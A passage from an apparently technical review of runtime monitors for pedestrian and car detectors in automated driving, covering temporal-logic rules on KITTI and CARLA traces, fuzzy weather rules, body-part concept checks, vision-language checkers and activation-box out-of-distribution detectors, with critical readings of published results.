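    ⇒ in the next frame there is an object b
      with area(a ∩ b) > 0
```

Hekmatnejad and colleagues list the SqueezeDet detector's output for six KITTI frames, with an assumed 25 frames per second and an image width of 1,100 pixels. The table shows the left and right edges of the pedestrian boxes, with each object's ID number in brackets. All these boxes are more than 126 pixels tall.

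| Frame | Middle of the image | Right of the image | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 522–632 (3) | 861–954 (4) | met |
| 1 | no pedestrian box | 877–972 (3) | met |
| 2 | 511–724 (2) | 911–1001 (3) | met |
| 3 | 541–649 (3) | 938–998 (5) | broken |
| 4 | 551–658 (2) | no box | met |
| 5 | 552–669 (3) | no box | no next frame |

The pedestrian on the right disappears after frame 3, about 100 pixels from the edge, and the monitor raises an alarm at frame 4. The person in the middle is probably riding a bicycle, because in three frames the pedestrian box lies inside a box labelled "cyclist". In frame 1 only the cyclist box remains, but it overlaps the earlier pedestrian box, which satisfies the rule.

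A simpler formula would check for the same identity in the next frame, but it would raise three alarms on this trace, two of them false, because the identities are mixed up.

Whether frame 3 violates the rule also depends on the engineer's definitions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues count every object in this trace as close to a border, so the trace doesn't violate their version of the rule. A confidence threshold of 0.8, which PerceMon uses in a similar rule, would also exempt this pedestrian, whose score was 0.76.

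Their version also allows an object to vanish if another object may have hidden it. In frame 3, a box labelled "car" overlaps the pedestrian, so this exception would cancel the alarm too. But the box is 78 pixels wide and 195 tall, an odd shape for a car, and it's gone in the next frame. If it is a ghost detection, the rule would miss one detector error because of another. A stricter exception would require the hiding object to still be present in the next frame.

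The same rule can find mistakes in human labels. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used it to check KITTI's "largely occluded" labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the program found three with inconsistent labels in under two seconds.

The formulas themselves can contain mistakes. Another PerceMon rule requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. The printed formula requires only that there be some object in the previous frame such that, if the identities match, the boxes overlap. Any object with a different identity satisfies this automatically, so the rule can't be broken when the previous frame contains two or more objects. The condition should hold for every object in the previous frame instead. In the trace above, identity 3 jumps from the right of the image to the middle between frames 2 and 3, which only the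 corrected formula would catch.

### Checking time

The vanishing rule compares pairs of objects, a and b. With n objects per frame and k object variables in the formula, the program may have to check n^k combinations. Five objects and three variables give 5³ = 125 combinations, and 50 objects would give 125,000. The program can skip most of them by checking an object's class and size before comparing it with others.

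Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the checking time per frame in the CARLA simulator, for a rule that a confident detection must also have existed in the previous frame and for the overlap rule:

| Average number of objects | Previous-frame rule | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Going from five objects to ten increased the time by a factor of 39 for one rule and 27 for the other, although the number of pairs only quadrupled. The paper doesn't explain the jump. Even 0.63 milliseconds is negligible at ten frames per second, but the measurements stop at ten objects, and a busy crossing can have many more.

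### 200 simulated drives

Yang and Wang's system, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), generates a monitor program from an STL formula. They tested it in CARLA with the detector YOLOv4 and one requirement: any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead must have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor took less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

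In 100 normal runs with clear visibility, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 runs had rain, fog, low sun or pedestrians partly hidden by street furniture. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of these, and the monitor caught 29 (93.5%). In one of them, glare made the detector miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

These samples are small, so with 29 of 31 caught, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run, which would be about two false alarms an hour if a run lasted one minute. They give no false alarm count for the 69 hard runs in which the detector met the requirement, although rain and fog seem more likely to cause false alarms than clear weather.

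The 93.5% is also not the share of dangerous errors that the monitor catches, because a run counted as a failure if the detector broke the same requirement that the monitor checks. Ghost detections and boxes of the wrong size were therefore left out. The pedestrian behind the mailbox counted as a failure, although the detector never lost them. By the usual IoU test, the detections in those three frames could be correct and the alarm false.

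In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. (COCO, the dataset the paper uses to describe the detector's accuracy, has no statue class, so that label may only be an illustration.) The monitor worked as specified, but it missed these failures because the requirement applies only to objects classified as pedestrians.

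Yang and Wang propose to close the gap with a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. Checking this rule requires the ground truth, so it can be used in testing but not in a moving car. A monitor could instead check that nothing labelled "statue" moves. This would catch a walking pedestrian, but not one standing at the kerb.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a formal specification is usually incomplete, but a reader can find such gaps in a written rule before any test. For example, the requirement covers only objects "classified as a pedestrian", so it misses every pedestrian with the wrong label. It could instead cover every object of roughly human size and shape, but this would cause more false alarms on bollards and signs.

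### Rules about when a detector fails

Another kind of rule describes the conditions in which a detector tends to fail, such as low sun or a dark street. Such a rule doesn't need a bounding box, so it can warn of missed objects.

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, learned such rules from scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They described four traffic situations in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. For each situation, the game produced 950 training images with random variations in weather, time of day, and the cars' models, colours and positions. They ran the detector SqueezeDet on the images and marked whether its output for each one was correct. They then used standard rule-learning methods to search for conditions that separated the two groups.

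To test the rules for failure, Kim and colleagues generated 500 new images that satisfied each one:

| Situation | Learned conditions for failure (shortened) | Failure rate without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car across a traffic island | car within 8.84 m, model "Pranger" | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hiding another | after 7:30, weather not "neutral", nearer car within 11.3 m | 27.7% | 44.9% |
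| Cars merging with the sun ahead | before 8:00, "neutral" weather, certain heading and colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in | three particular models in certain colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The first rule is easy to read and shows, surprisingly, that the detector failed more often on close cars than on distant ones. When the car was more than about 11 m away, the share of correct images rose from 65.3% to 89.4%. The time limit in the third rule is consistent with glare from the rising sun.

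The fourth rule is readable, but nobody can tell from it why the detector failed. One of its conditions is that the first car's green value lies between 92.25 and 158. Still, the rise in the failure rate from 10.4% to 57.3% on 500 new images is too large to be luck. The table also shows only the best of four learning methods. For the same situation, another method produced a rule under which the failure rate was 9.9%, slightly lower than without any rule.

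These rules would work poorly as monitors. The rules for failure had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero. They also depend on the distance and model of the other car, which the system may not know if the detector has missed that car. Only the time and the weather can be known without the detector. The rules are more useful for generating difficult test images.

### Ten fuzzy rules for weather and light

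The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* checks the YOLOv5 detector using only conditions that a car can measure or look up. Its rules come from real photographs in BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. After removing images with incomplete labels, the researchers had 6,127 for training and 2,626 for validation. The data for each image include the weather, scene type and time of day, along with measurements such as brightness and contrast.

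The program groups similar conditions and describes each group by a typical example, the prototype. A new image belongs to a group to a degree between 0 and 1:

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between the image's conditions and the prototype, and σ measures how spread out the group is. An image identical to the prototype has a membership of 1, and an image at distance σ has 0.5. A rule then links each group to reliable or unreliable detection.

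The program found ten groups, two of them unreliable:

- clear weather, city street, night, brightness 18.2, contrast 2.18, clearness 0.12
- overcast, city street, daytime, brightness 111.2, contrast 3.28, clearness 0.48

The reliable groups included a snowy city street by day. The researchers used the groups to write an operational design domain in a standard format, with the two unreliable groups as exclusions. A person can read these exclusions, but they give only one value each for brightness, contrast and clearness, not a range, so an engineer can't tell how dark a street has to be before an exclusion applies.

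The researchers compared the fuzzy rules with other monitors that used the same conditions. One test counted any missed object as an error, and another counted only hazardous misses, meaning a missed car directly ahead. The published safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but in the first test they add up to anything from 39.6% to 47.5%. Some rows seem to use a different number of images. The first three columns below are ratios calculated from the published figures, so this problem doesn't affect them:

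| Monitor | Images with any miss that it rejected | Rejections that were right | Hazardous misses rejected | Availability cost in the hazard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 46% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 47% | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 48% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 40% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 55% | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy rules reduced availability by far the least, but only because they rarely raised an alarm. There were only about a dozen hazardous misses, and the rules caught none of them. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims a better increase in safety than other monitors. No monitor in the table did clearly better than random rejection. The neural network, for example, caught 85% of hazardous misses by rejecting more than three quarters of all images.

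The researchers say the safety gain was low because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. This doesn't fit the first test, in which about four in ten images still contained a missed object. A more likely explanation is that weather and light are too coarse to predict misses. Thousands of images share the same conditions, and whether the detector misses a particular car depends mostly on that car and what stands in front of it.

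Single images also can't show how long a miss lasts. In the paper's example system, the tracker loses a car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The safety case rests on the cautious assumption that every single miss of a stopped car causes a crash. With a stopped car every 500 m, this gives 5.1 hazardous misses per 10,000 frames, or about one every three minutes at ten frames per second. Testers would need whole drives to measure how often 14 misses occur in a row.

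### Temporal rules over learned embeddings

All the rules so far use named quantities, such as class, distance or brightness. Some conditions are hard to express that way, like a robot's gripper holding an object. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define such conditions by example. A pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The engineer supplies reference images, and the condition holds if the current embedding is close enough to the embedding of any reference image.

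In their example, the rule is "always: object not grasped", and the distance limit is 0.409. In four consecutive frames, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin below the limit falls from 0.082 in the first frame to about −0.02 in the last, where the gripper closes on the object, so the robustness of the whole rule is about −0.02.

The limit comes from labelled recordings, and engineers can set it to favour precision or recall. In a simple navigation task, a more cautious limit raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On real recordings of robot arms, the method had a mean F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a small vision-language model that newer ones have long outperformed. Kapoor and colleagues did not test the method on object detectors.

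These rules are only partly readable. "Always: object not grasped" is clear, and a person can look at the reference images. But nobody can tell whether 0.409 is a sensible limit, or which image feature moved the distance past it. The limit also has to be set again for every new network. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are not yet fully interpretable. An alarm could show the current image next to the nearest reference image, which would help an engineer judge the alarm but not correct the rule.

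### What simulated drives can show about rare events

A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene hundreds of times with only the fog or the sun changed, and its ground truth lets testers measure recall. But it doesn't reveal how often such scenes occur on real roads. The overall failure rate depends on both:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (frequency of the condition × failure rate in it)

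Simulation can estimate the failure rate in each condition, but how often each condition occurs has to be measured in real traffic. These frequencies also determine what share of alarms are correct. Suppose one drive in 100 resembles FAME's hard runs. The monitor would then raise a correct alarm in about 0.29% of all drives. If its false alarm rate in normal drives were 3.6%, the upper limit that Yang and Wang calculate, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. If the rate were zero, all of its alarms would be correct. A hundred normal runs are too few to tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 runs without a false alarm.

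A simulator can produce that many runs, but only from the streets, weather and objects that its designers included. It can also affect the detector in ways that nobody records. Grand Theft Auto V placed pedestrians in some of the scenes that Kim and colleagues generated, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The learned rules couldn't include these pedestrians, because the game doesn't list them.

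Recorded drives can supply some of the missing evidence. The vanishing rule needs no ground truth, so engineers can run it on unlabelled recordings and inspect only the alarms. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest searching recordings this way and rebuilding the violations in a simulator. The search would show how often the detector's output breaks the rule on real drives, but it would miss a pedestrian whom the detector labels as a statue in every frame.

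## Rules about parts and visible properties, tested across datasets

The rules so far use a box's class, size, position and movement, but not the image inside it. A pedestrian mislabelled as a statue can therefore pass all of them if the pedestrian stands still. Rules can also use what people know about how objects look, for example that a person has a head and limbs and a car has wheels. A detector that outputs only "person" and "car" does not detect heads or wheels, so a rule about parts needs a second network to find them. This second network, called a concept network, recognises properties that people have names for, such as colours, shapes and body parts.

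### One rule in two directions

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, start from the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person, and also test its converse:

body part here ⇒ person here

person here ⇒ body part inside the box

The second rule can catch ghost detections. The first can catch missed people, which the earlier rules can't do because a missed person has no box to test. If a van hides half of a man, the detector may miss him while a part detector still finds his legs. Legs that belong to no reported person break the rule, and their position shows where to look for the missed person.

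Schwalbe and colleagues attached very small concept networks to two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet. These networks use the detector's internal activations to mark the pixels that show an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle. Each mark has a confidence between 0 and 1, so the rule can be partly true. If a is the confidence in a body part and b the confidence in a person at the same pixel, one version of the rule is:

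truth = 1 − a + a · b

For a leg with a confidence of 0.9 and a person with a confidence of 0.1, the truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19, which is low enough to raise an alarm.

For EfficientDet, the paper reports a recall of at least 98% at a precision of at least 60%. These minimums are close to what a monitor would achieve by flagging every image, which would give a recall of 100% and a precision of roughly 58%, the share of test images that the other published scores imply contained an error of this kind. A strict threshold was more useful, with a precision of at least 95% and a recall of at least 10%.

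The converse rule separated ghost detections from correct boxes very well, with an AUROC of about 0.98 for EfficientDet. But only 0.03% of EfficientDet's boxes were ghosts by the paper's definition, and the best F1 score was about 0.1, because most alarms were false.

### Body parts without a person

A concept network that uses the detector's own activations can only find limbs that the detector has registered in some form. Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, instead trained a separate detector for eight body parts, including heads, hands and feet. Their monitor compares its boxes with the person boxes:

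- If a part box overlaps no person box by more than a set share of the part's area, the monitor reports a missed person.
- If a person box contains no part, the monitor reports a ghost detection.

The study compared three monitors: a second detector for whole people, a separate part detector, and a single network trained on people and parts together. All three were trained on DensePose, a set of COCO photographs with labelled body parts. The table shows what share of the COCO test images with a missed person each monitor flagged.

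| Detector | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% | 44% | 52% |
| YOLOX | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% | 42% | 52% |

The part monitors wrongly flagged about 3% to 6% of the images without a missed person, and the second person detector wrongly flagged less than 1.5%. On Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, the part monitors caught almost as many misses, 33% to 49%.

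Schwaiger and colleagues counted the missed people that a monitor located and subtracted the "ghost body parts" it reported where nobody stood. The result was up to nine times higher for a monitor that used body parts than for a second person detector. Their abstract describes this as reducing missed people by a factor of up to 9, which is not what the figure measures. About half of the images with a missed person still passed without an alarm.

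One likely reason is crowds. If the detector misses a child standing in front of an adult, the child's head lies inside the adult's box, and the rule accepts it as the adult's. Requiring one head per person would catch this case, but it would also flag every person whose head is hidden.

The abstract's other figure, up to 50% fewer ghost detections, comes from training the network on people and parts together, not from the monitor. On COCO, this training cut the number of images with a ghost from 799 to 432 for YOLOX. The monitor caught only 9 of those 432, perhaps because a network that mistakes a coat on a hook for a person also detects arms on it.

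The test conditions favored the monitor. The detectors were trained on only 13,483 images and missed at least one person in about a third of the test images. If Cascade R-CNN missed someone in only 5% of images and the monitor's rates stayed the same, about 31% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 81% in the test. The researchers also excluded people whose boxes covered less than 2,247 square pixels, which for the KITTI camera would exclude a standing adult more than about 17 m away.

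A monitor without human-readable rules can also catch missed people. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a network to compare YOLOv8's activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the share of people found in the accepted COCO images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. With the same threshold on drawings, paintings, tattoos and bad-weather pictures, it rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. Their alarm applies to the whole image, whereas a leg that doesn't belong to any detected person shows where the detector may have missed someone.

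### Judging a box by its parts

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, check the class of each reported box in five steps:

1. The monitor cuts the box out of the image and scales it to a standard size.
2. A filter turns the crop into a single-channel picture of edges that depends little on colour or lighting.
3. A concept network scores ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars.
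4. A small classifier chooses the class from these ten scores alone.
5. If this class differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm.

Researchers call steps 3 and 4 a concept bottleneck model, because all the information the classifier gets about the image passes through the named concepts. An alarm can therefore include the reasons for it, such as "person, but no head, arm or leg found". The monitor works with any kind of detector, since it needs only the detector's boxes and the image.

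The monitor was trained on Broden, a collection of pictures with labelled parts. On Broden's test pictures, it recognised each part with 90% to 95% accuracy. If the errors were independent, all five body-part scores would be right in about two thirds of cases. The monitor gave the correct final class for 87.4% of people and 90.3% of cars. At that accuracy, it would reject roughly one correctly detected person in eight.

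The colour filter slightly reduces accuracy on clean pictures but matters a great deal on altered ones. Keser and colleagues applied nine kinds of disturbance at medium severity:

| Pictures | People, plain | People, with filter | Cars, plain | Cars, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Brighter | 34% | 86% | 65% | 89% |
| Fog | 35% | 85% | 69% | 87% |
| Compression | 35% | 84% | 70% | 88% |
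| Snow | 35% | 65% | 68% | 78% |

For people, the plain version fell to between 33% and 35% under every disturbance. Oddly, compression did as much damage as fog, and the plain version may simply have been weak. A monitor that ignores colour also can't use rules about colour, such as the order of the lamps in a traffic light, and these tests don't measure that drawback of the filter.

### From Broden to COCO and KITTI

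Keser and colleagues then ran the monitor on real detectors, at first without further training. On COCO, YOLOv5 produced about 3,000 person boxes that overlapped no labelled person. The monitor caught 4% of them, and only about one in five of its alarms was correct. For cars, it caught 12% of such boxes, and 26% to 35% of its alarms were correct.

Labeling errors were part of the problem. The researchers looked at more than 50 of the supposed ghosts that the monitor had accepted, and most came from missing or inaccurate labels. But even if four fifths of all the supposed ghosts it accepted were real people, the monitor would have caught only about 17% of the true ghosts.

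The tests on KITTI used the monitor to check the detector SqueezeDet, and also counted badly placed boxes as errors. The monitor was run first unchanged, then after fine-tuning on SqueezeDet's own boxes, each marked as right or wrong, from about 3,700 images.

| Boxes | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 96% | 7% | 81% | 56% |
| Pedestrians | 83% | 1% | 72% | 95% |

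Fine-tuning made the monitor useful, but the monitor also learned one detector's mistakes. A new detector might therefore require new training, which the researchers had wanted to avoid. They also split the KITTI images at random, so similar frames from one drive may have ended up in both the training and test data.

Badly placed boxes remain difficult for any monitor that receives only the crop. If a box contains half a car, the box may be shifted or a tree may be hiding the other half. Keser and colleagues suggest including a small margin around the box.

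### Rules that the training data never break

A concept network for wheels can learn from pictures with and without wheels. It's harder to train a network to judge a whole rule, such as "a car has wheels", if every car in the data obeys it. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. A person supplies the rules, and the network learns to judge from an image whether each one holds.

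An implication A ⇒ B is false only if A is true and B is false. The simplest way to estimate the chance of a violation is to multiply the probability that A is true by the probability that B is false. If a network assigns a probability of 90% to a car and 60% to wheels, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%. But this assumes that cars and wheels occur independently, which they don't.

Ascárate and colleagues instead build artificial violations, which they call chimeras. For the car rule, the program would take the internal features of a picture with a car as evidence about A, and those of a picture without wheels as evidence about B. A is known to be true and B false, so the program can label the combination as a violation, and nobody needs to photograph a car without wheels.

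They tested the method on CLEVRER (simulated videos of colliding objects), Open Images (photographs) and VidOR (videos of people and objects). The figures are AUROC values for telling violations from normal cases:

| Data | Multiplied probabilities | Trained without chimeras | Trained with chimeras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Open Images | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.899 |
| VidOR | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

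Without chimeras (artificial rule violations), the network learned to classify everything as normal. With them, a single network without the step-by-step logical structure did almost as well, so the gain comes from the chimeras. The tests covered only scenes that break a rule, so it is unclear how well the method would find detector errors.

Ascárate and colleagues state two conditions for their approach. The first is that the vocabulary of concepts can express the rule. The ten parts that Keser and colleagues use would fail this condition for some errors. They can't distinguish a lorry from a car, because both have wheels, windows, headlights, doors and a licence plate, or a statue from a person, because both have a head, arms and legs.

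The second condition is that the rules must not encode accidents of the dataset. One of the paper's own rules for Open Images shows the danger:

land vehicle ⇒ bicycle and car

The network recognised violations of this rule almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989. But the rule is absurd, because an ordinary photograph of a car without a bicycle violates it. A high score shows only that the network can apply the rule. A person has to judge whether the rule makes sense, and can do so because it is written in words.

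### Readable rules with opaque inputs

The rule "a person has a head" is easy to dispute, but another neural network decides whether a head is present. If that network labels any round shape above a coat as a head, the rule is still readable but the alarm is misleading. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds that an output that predicts a concept correctly may also carry other information. For example, a "wheel" score could also encode asphalt, and the classifier could use that information.

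Supporters of concept networks can reply that the second network is smaller, can be tested separately and fails in different ways. The argument from size is the weakest. Keser and colleagues' concept network has 18 layers, and nobody can follow its calculations by reading them. SqueezeDet is a very small detector, so the monitor may not be simpler than the network it checks.

Separate testing is an advantage because a tester can measure how often the network finds a head, whereas "neuron 311" has no correct value to compare with. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) add another test. They train several models separately, then combine the concept network of one with the classifier of another. If "wheel" means the same in both, accuracy should hardly change.

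On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, the swap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers also trained models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes while giving the concept labels less and less weight. Accuracy on the final task stayed almost perfect, but the accuracy of the concept outputs and the accuracy after a swap both fell to chance level.

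This result casts doubt on the readability of the monitor with the best KITTI figures. KITTI has no labels for wheels or heads, and Keser and colleagues fine-tuned their monitor on whether each box was right. They don't report whether its "wheel" output still indicated wheels afterwards. The monitor that caught 95% of the wrong pedestrian boxes may be less readable than the one that caught 1%. Labelling parts in a few hundred KITTI crops would show whether it is.

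The swap test can't find errors that all the models share. In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, wings always appear against a blue background, so a network may learn to treat blue as evidence for wings even if every label is correct. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a concept model to match an existing network, which may also copy that network's shortcuts into the new model.

Some evidence suggests that part detectors fail differently from person detectors. In the study by Schwaiger and colleagues, the part detector caught far more misses than a second person detector trained on the same photographs. Some of the gap reflects the part detector's higher false alarm rate, but giving the second network a different task seems to help more than giving it the same one. Rechecking with another network doesn't always help. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) used one to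 recheck crops of people seen from drones, and at places outside the training data, the change in YOLO11n's false detections was not distinguishable from zero.

Concept networks that share their first layers with the detector are less independent of it, and the effect of sharing has to be measured case by case.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model could remove the limit of ten fixed parts, because an engineer could ask it "is there a wheel in this box?" and change the question without training a new network. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) used Gemini-2.5 to judge whether a named item, such as a helmet, was visible inside a marked box. Its answers differed from the dataset's labels in 78 of 1,000 sampled pairs of captions. Human checkers decided the model was wrong in 55 of these cases and the labels in 23. They didn't check the cases where model and label agreed, so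 the count leaves out any errors the two shared.

*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) reports that nearly every robot search for an absent object ended in a false find when there was no visual check. Adding a check with SAM3, a model that locates objects named in text, reduced the rate to between 8% and 22%.

Other results are much worse. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, 2026) tested how well three models could list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime driving images. GPT-4.5-preview gave a fully correct list for 28.7% of the images and GPT-4o for 22.9%. Both missed objects far more often than they listed objects that weren't there (GPT-4o had 2,123 misses and 154 false additions), which is a serious weakness if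 they are used to check for objects that a detector missed.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tested a checking scheme in which the model LLaVA listed the objects in each image five times and GPT-4o judged whether the first list agreed with the others. It flagged 98% of the wrong lists but also 92% of the right ones. Only a third of the lists it flagged were wrong, hardly more than the 31% expected from flagging lists at random. The scheme compares texts with each other, not with the image, so its results are weak evidence of how well a model would check a detector's boxes. Newer models also outperform all three.

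In *INSPECT* (2026), a study of robot assembly, a verifier trained for the task recognised 11 of 20 false claims about what the camera showed, and the general model Qwen3-VL recognised none. Twenty claims are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a reason to test general models specifically on false statements, because a checker that agrees with everything looks accurate as long as the detector is usually right.

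Delay is the larger obstacle in a car. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues measured an average of six seconds per reply, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 m. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) reports 0.5 to 3 seconds per video clip for a model on a local graphics card, or 7 to 42 m at the same speed. Models that don't generate text are much faster. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than 63 frames per second for the image part of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions. But that part alone outputs a list of numbers, not an answer a person can read.

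A model that is too slow to run while the car is driving can still label training data beforehand. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to label the concepts in the training images, then trains a small concept network on these labels. The small network runs quickly and uses little memory. The same method could produce the missing part labels for KITTI. The small network would also learn the larger model's mistakes, so people would need to check a sample of the labels before training it.

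## Rules combined with learned out-of-distribution detectors

A learned out-of-distribution (OOD) detector records how a network responds to familiar data and raises an alarm when the network responds differently to a new image or object. Readable rules don't use this information, so the two kinds of monitor might catch different errors. Whether combining them improves safety depends on how closely the learned detector's alarms match the object detector's mistakes and how many false alarms each monitor adds.

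### Boxes around activations

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, built a learned OOD detector for Faster R-CNN. That object detector proposes up to 1,000 regions per image, computes 1,024 activation values for each region, and derives the class and the final bounding box from those values. BAM, short for box abstraction monitor, draws "boxes" of another kind, which are ranges of activation values. It builds them in four steps:

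1. It runs the object detector on the training images and collects the activation values behind every confident detection, separately for each class.
2. It groups the detections of a class into clusters with similar values.
3. For each cluster, it records the smallest and largest value of each of the 1,024 activations. Together, these limits form one box.
4. It widens the boxes until they contain 95% of the familiar detections.

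In operation, BAM raises an alarm if the values of a new detection lie in none of the boxes for its class.

An invented example with only two activations shows why one class needs several boxes. Suppose the pedestrians in the training data form two groups. In one group, the first activation is between 2 and 3 and the second is between 5 and 7. In the other, the first is between 8 and 9 and the second is between 1 and 2. A new "pedestrian" with the values 5 and 4 lies outside both groups' boxes and triggers an alarm. A single box around all the pedestrians would accept this detection, because it would range from 2 to 9 for the first activation and from 1 to 7 for the second.

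Chen and colleagues set minimum and maximum limits on bounding-box sizes in much the same way as BAM sets limits on activations, but nobody can say what an activation stands for. In one experiment, BAM had 7,000 boxes for cars alone. Each box has a minimum and a maximum for 1,024 activations, which makes about 14 million limits. A reviewer who checked one limit a minute without a break would need about 27 years.

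Wu and colleagues tested BAM on everyday photographs that contained none of the classes the object detector knew, so every bounding box the detector drew was wrong. They set BAM to accept 95% of familiar objects and measured how many of the wrong detections it accepted. With one detector trained on KITTI, BAM accepted 3.7% of the wrong detections in COCO photographs, compared with 16.0% for VOS, an older method that requires retraining the object detector. With the same type of detector trained on BDD100K, the figures were 37.8% and 48.9%. BAM did better than VOS in 16 of 18 comparisons. It added 0.3 milliseconds per detection on KITTI, and 9 milliseconds for an image with 1,000 proposals when it searched the 7,000 boxes for cars.

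An out-of-distribution detector that accepts 95% of familiar objects wrongly flags the other 5%. A KITTI image has about 5.3 labelled objects, so if the alarms were independent, about 24% of ordinary images would contain at least one false alarm.

BAM relies on Faster R-CNN computing separate values for each object. One-stage detectors such as YOLO process the whole image at once, and Wu and colleagues suggest building a monitor for every cell of the image grid. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022), Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues chose a simpler solution for a YOLO variant trained on Cityscapes. They calculated a normal range for each neuron from 500 images and counted how many neurons fell outside their range in a new image. They compared this count with the counts for 100 other familiar images. If three of those had a count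 at least as high, the new image gets a score of 0.03. The engineer decides how low a score must be to trigger an alarm.

An earlier version for image classifiers had separate ranges for each class. Hashemi and colleagues dropped the per-class ranges because a pedestrian fills only a small part of a street scene and affects different neurons depending on where they stand. Their alarm therefore applies to the whole image and can't show which detection is suspect. They used KITTI as one of the unfamiliar datasets, although KITTI and Cityscapes both show German streets filmed from a car.

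### Unfamiliar images and wrong detections

The point at which an image counts as unfamiliar is a matter of definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that only the training images are unambiguously familiar. Their example is a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It was right on 93.7% of the original pictures, 80.4% at double the brightness and 37.9% at four times the brightness. If pictures at double brightness count as unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, and about four out of five of its alarms are false because the network classified those pictures correctly.

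The opposite case, a wrong detection in an ordinary scene, is more dangerous. The frame-wide "car" that Naik and colleagues found in a street scene is an example. An OOD detector that judges whole images would not be expected to reject that scene, but a rule on the shape of the box catches the error.

A classifier that knows only cats and dogs can't label a frog correctly, so rejecting a picture of one is always right. But an object detector can handle the frog correctly by drawing no box around it. A monitor that rejected the whole image would then raise a false alarm, while one like BAM, which checks only reported detections, would not.

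Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to test monitors on the network's actual errors. They call an input on which the network is wrong "out of model scope". (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term for an input for which the network's usual internal features are absent.) In experiments with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, two network designs and six monitors, Guérin's team found that excellent OOD results can give a false impression of safety and don't reliably show which monitor catches errors best.

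They also recommend that engineers exclude training images the network misclassifies when building the monitor, because the monitor would otherwise treat the activations behind known errors as normal. BAM as published learns from all confident detections, including incorrect ones.

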